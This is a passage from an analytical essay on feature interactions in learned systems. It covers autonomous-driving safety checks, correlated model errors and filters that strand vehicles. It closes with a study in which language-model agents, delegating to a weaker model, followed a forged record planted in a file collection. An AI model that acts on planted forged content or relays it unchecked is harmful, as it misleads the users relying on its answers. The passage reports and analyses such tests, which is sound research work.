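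The exposure data needed to calculate a rate is missing too. Companies report miles, but an interaction can happen only while the relevant features are active together, so millions of miles driven with working traffic lights provide almost no evidence about a blackout. For Waymo, the relevant exposure would be the number of dark junctions its cars approached and how many other cars were requesting help at the time.

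Serious events are also too rare for precise estimates. The October 2023 accident was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise's cars. If such injuries occur independently, one in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of one in about 200 million miles to one in about 900,000. That range is for all pedestrian injuries. Those caused by feature interactions would be a smaller group, and the strict definition would exclude this accident from it.

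A useful database would record which features were active, what each commanded, which command the actuator received and what mode the software was in. It would also need this information from a sample of uneventful trips, so researchers could compare how often a combination occurred with how often it led to harm.

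## When the features are learned models

A record of what each feature commanded helps investigators only if they can tell whether each command was right. Judging a command is harder when the feature is a learned model, a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules an engineer wrote. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) argues that the feature-interaction problem returns in a more severe form when engineers build systems from such models.

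### The argument from missing specifications

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers can build a large system from separate parts because each part has a specification, which settles whether its output is right for a given input.
2. Specifications let them trace a wrong result to the part that caused it. Correcting that part never makes the system less correct.
3. Learned models have no such specification. Developers use machine learning because they can't write one, and they measure only how often the outputs suit a set of examples.
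4. So when a combination of learned models produces a bad result, there may be no broken contract to find, and improving one model may make the whole system worse.

Tax software illustrates the first two steps. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault is in the income calculation.

For the last two, Kästner and colleagues use a photo-captioning program that Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied in 2017. The program has three learned models. A detector scores how likely various objects are to be in the picture. A language model turns the detected words into 500 plausible sentences without access to the picture. A ranker then compares the sentences with the picture and picks one.

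The program captioned one photograph "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although the photograph showed no computer. The detector had given "computer" a score of 0.91. Nushi's group corrected the detector's output by hand, deleting "computer" and raising the score of everything really in the picture to 1. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, but the photograph showed no person. Kästner and colleagues suggest that raising the score for "glasses" from 0.63 to 1 favoured sentences that mentioned glasses, and that the language model scored a person in glasses as more plausible than a bear in glasses.

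A contract could define which component is at fault, for instance by allowing the language model to mention only detected objects. But the contract might fix this caption and make others worse, because adding objects also helps the program when the detector has missed something.

The third premise is too strong if it means that learned models can have no requirements at all. Kästner and colleagues don't claim this. They point out that ordinary software rarely has a complete specification either, and that developers can state some properties of a learned model. Nobody can specify the best path through a busy junction, but developers can require that the car not hit anything solid, and a program can check any proposed path against that requirement. The argument is therefore stronger for driving quality than for collision avoidance.

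### Correct on average

A model with 95% accuracy sometimes breaks its requirement even when it runs alone, so under the strict definition no failure involving it counts as a feature-interaction failure. A workable alternative is to call a model independently correct if it meets its requirement in a specified share of cases from a specified population.

Combining features can undermine this kind of correctness in two ways. First, one feature can change the mix of inputs that another feature's model receives. For example, if cruise control follows the car ahead more closely, that car blocks the camera's view of pedestrians more often. Second, when a system uses two models, its failure rate depends on how often their errors coincide.

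Suppose two models each give the right answer in 9,500 of 10,000 scenes, and both are wrong in the same c scenes. If one is a backup for the other, so that only one needs to be right, the system fails in c scenes. If they form a chain in which both must be right, it fails in 1,000 − c scenes.

| How the errors fall | Both wrong (c) | Accuracy if either is enough | Accuracy if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
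| Never together | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Independently | 25 | 99.75% | 90.25% |
| Half of them together | 250 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| Always together | 500 | 95% | 95% |

Both models score 95% in every row when tested separately, so finding out which row describes the system requires running both on the same scenes. The system can get worse even when one model's score improves. For example, retraining might raise the first model to 96% but leave it with 400 errors that all fall on scenes the second model also gets wrong. A backup system that used to fail in 25 scenes would then fail in 400.

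*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that software for combining sensor data often assumes that faults are independent. This assumption is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera and leaves the radar unaffected, but not when a software fault delays or corrupts the data before it is combined.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines a mainly learned path planner with a rule-based one. In 1,118 simulated scenarios, a shared check rejected any path that it predicted would cause a collision. It rejected the learned planner's path in 0.37% of time steps and the rule-based planner's in 0.45%. If these rejections were independent, the check would reject both paths in about 3 of the 166,806 time steps, but it rejected both in 197.

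Part of the excess is expected, because the same traffic is difficult for both planners and one dangerous moment spans several steps. Multiplying the two rates is invalid for the same reasons. With the shared check in place, the learned planner alone had 15 at-fault collisions, the rule-based planner had 17, and the combination had 16. Adding the second planner raised the average driving score from 93.4 to 94.2 but did not reduce collisions, though ten of the 16 were artefacts of the benchmark that no planner could have avoided. In four of the 14 scenario types, the combination scored below the better planner because it sometimes switched to the weaker planner's path.

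Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors coincide more when the models are more accurate, so improving a system's components may make their failures less independent.

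### One network instead of many features

Kästner and colleagues observe that people divide problems because they can't handle the whole, a limit that machine learning doesn't have. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the resulting design for cars, in which one network receives the sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration, and developers train all of it together.

This removes the kind of conflict behind the cruise-control crash. A single network sends one command, so an integration component like the one Ben Abdessalem's group tested in 2018 would have nothing to choose between. Joint training can also adjust the network's early stages to suit the later ones. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also calls the older approach of separate models for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable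 at scale.

But the car must still perform several tasks, and these can interfere with each other inside the network. According to *Divide and Merge* (2025), driving networks trained jointly on perception, prediction and planning usually detect and track objects less well than networks trained without prediction and planning.

In *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used a small network for robots that move through crowds. They trained one copy to predict where people would walk and another to plan the robot's path, then merged the changes from both into a single network. Each skill improved as they merged in more of its changes, but it levelled off lower when the other skill was also present.

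They attribute this to competition for the same weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. When each task used the 10% of weights that mattered most to it, 8.35% of the weights in use served both tasks. At 50%, the overlap was 39.25%. However, two random selections of a share K would overlap by K/(2 − K), which is 5.3% and 33.3%, so chance explains most of that rise. The lower ceiling is better evidence of a conflict. It breaks no stated requirement, but it resembles a feature interaction because the network performs each task well alone and less well alongside the other. There are no competing commands for an engineer to log.

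Tracing a failure to one part of such a network is difficult but sometimes possible. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) replaced only the planner in UniAD, a driving network whose internal stages produce readable outputs such as detected objects. In simulation, the original planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best of sixteen textbook planners completed the route using the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner.

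A replacement planner also drives at different speeds and meets the traffic at different moments, so some of the 31 avoided crashes may be due to luck. The other 151 crashes remain unexplained, because the replacement could have failed for different reasons. The method also depends on the readable outputs, so it would not work on a network that turned camera images directly into steering, which would have no separate planner to replace.

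### Where the network meets the safety check

Companies that use large driving networks often add a separate check. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a jointly trained model that still outputs objects and road layout, partly so that a separate layer on the car can verify the proposed path. Waymo's 2026 post adds that this layer enforces physical limits and traffic law and is itself based on AI. Its value depends on how often it fails in the same situations as the driving model. NVIDIA describes a similar arrangement for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, with a learned driving system alongside "a parallel classical safety stack".

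The companies' descriptions give no figures for how often the check overrides the network or what happens after it does, but researchers have measured this on smaller systems.

*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case, a simulated drone that a learned model steers through narrow mazes using laser measurements. A filter replaces any unsafe acceleration with a nearby safe one, and its output provably always stays within the safe set. The table shows how many of 108 flights reached the goal.

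| Training examples | Trained without filter, flown without | Trained without filter, flown with | Trained with filter, flown with | Trained with filter, flown without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 60 | 102 | 78 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 102 | 90 | 54 |
| About 83,000 | 102 | 102 | 96 | 72 |

In the first row, adding the filter cut arrivals from 90 to 60, although the drone never touched a wall with or without it. At one bend, the filter reduced the model's command to zero and the drone stopped. Its measurements then stayed the same, so the model repeated the command and the filter cancelled it again. This continued until time ran out.

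Both sets of flights used the same starting points and the same trained models, so at least 30 flights succeeded without the filter and failed with it. Each of these flights fits the strict definition, because the model reached the goal alone and the filter kept the model's commands safe, but together they left the drone stranded. The filter was still worth having, since on 72 other mazes the model alone hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights, and adding the filter prevented every collision.

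Training the model with the filter in place solved the problem in the first row but made the model depend on the filter. When the researchers removed the filter, arrivals fell from 102 to 78 and six flights hit a wall. Training two parts together may produce a better system whose parts no longer pass tests on their own. The table doesn't support a general rule, because with more examples, adding the filter afterwards worked better than training with it. Each figure also comes from only three training runs.

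Cars show a similar trade-off. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) added five traffic rules to a trained driving network without changing the network itself. On unfamiliar simulated scenes, the share of routes completed cleanly rose from 70.7% to 81.3%, and the share with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%. On a benchmark of familiar situations, the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. The rules can only restrict a command, so they sometimes stopped a car that would have driven on safely. In one case, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, the rules left no permitted command, and the car waited until the test timed out. The results without the rules on the unfamiliar scenes came from a public leaderboard rather than a fresh run, so part of the gain there could be variation between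 runs.

A stop is usually better than a collision, but Waymo's blackout showed that stopped cars can block an ambulance. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer meant to avoid unnecessary stops. When this layer rejects an action, it sends the violated limits back to the learned part and requests another action. It overrides the learned part only if the second action also fails the check. The paper proves that the chosen action is always safe if the verification is sound and a safe action exists.

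Such provisos matter because, as *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) points out, a filter operating outside the conditions it was designed for continues to alter commands without any guarantee. Assume-guarantee contracts have the same weakness. Tests may never reach the limits of those conditions. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), the rules for switching from a learned driver to a cautious backup never triggered, and the supervisor's whole effect came from routine limits on steering and throttle.

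### Language-model agents

Language-model agents, which use tools and hand tasks to each other, raise the same question in software. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 44 evaluations of multi-agent systems and listed isolating interaction effects as an open challenge.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, did test the parts separately. They asked 180 questions about fictional facts. The answers were in a collection of files that also contained a forged record. A strong model either read the files itself or relied on another model's report. The table shows how many answers followed the forged record in one version of the test.

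| Product | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong relying on weaker | Strong relying on an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did little harm when both models were strong. When one was weaker, the pair failed at about the same rate as the weaker model alone, so on average this was a component failure that the strong model did not correct.

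The answers to individual questions are less clear. In Claude Code, the combination made 20 errors, only five of them on questions that the weaker model had also got wrong alone. On nearly all of the other 15, both models had been right separately. An interaction could explain this pattern, but the study ran each test only once per question, and a model that gets about 12% of questions wrong at random would produce much the same pattern without one. Repeating each question many times, with each model alone and with the two together, would show which explanation is right.
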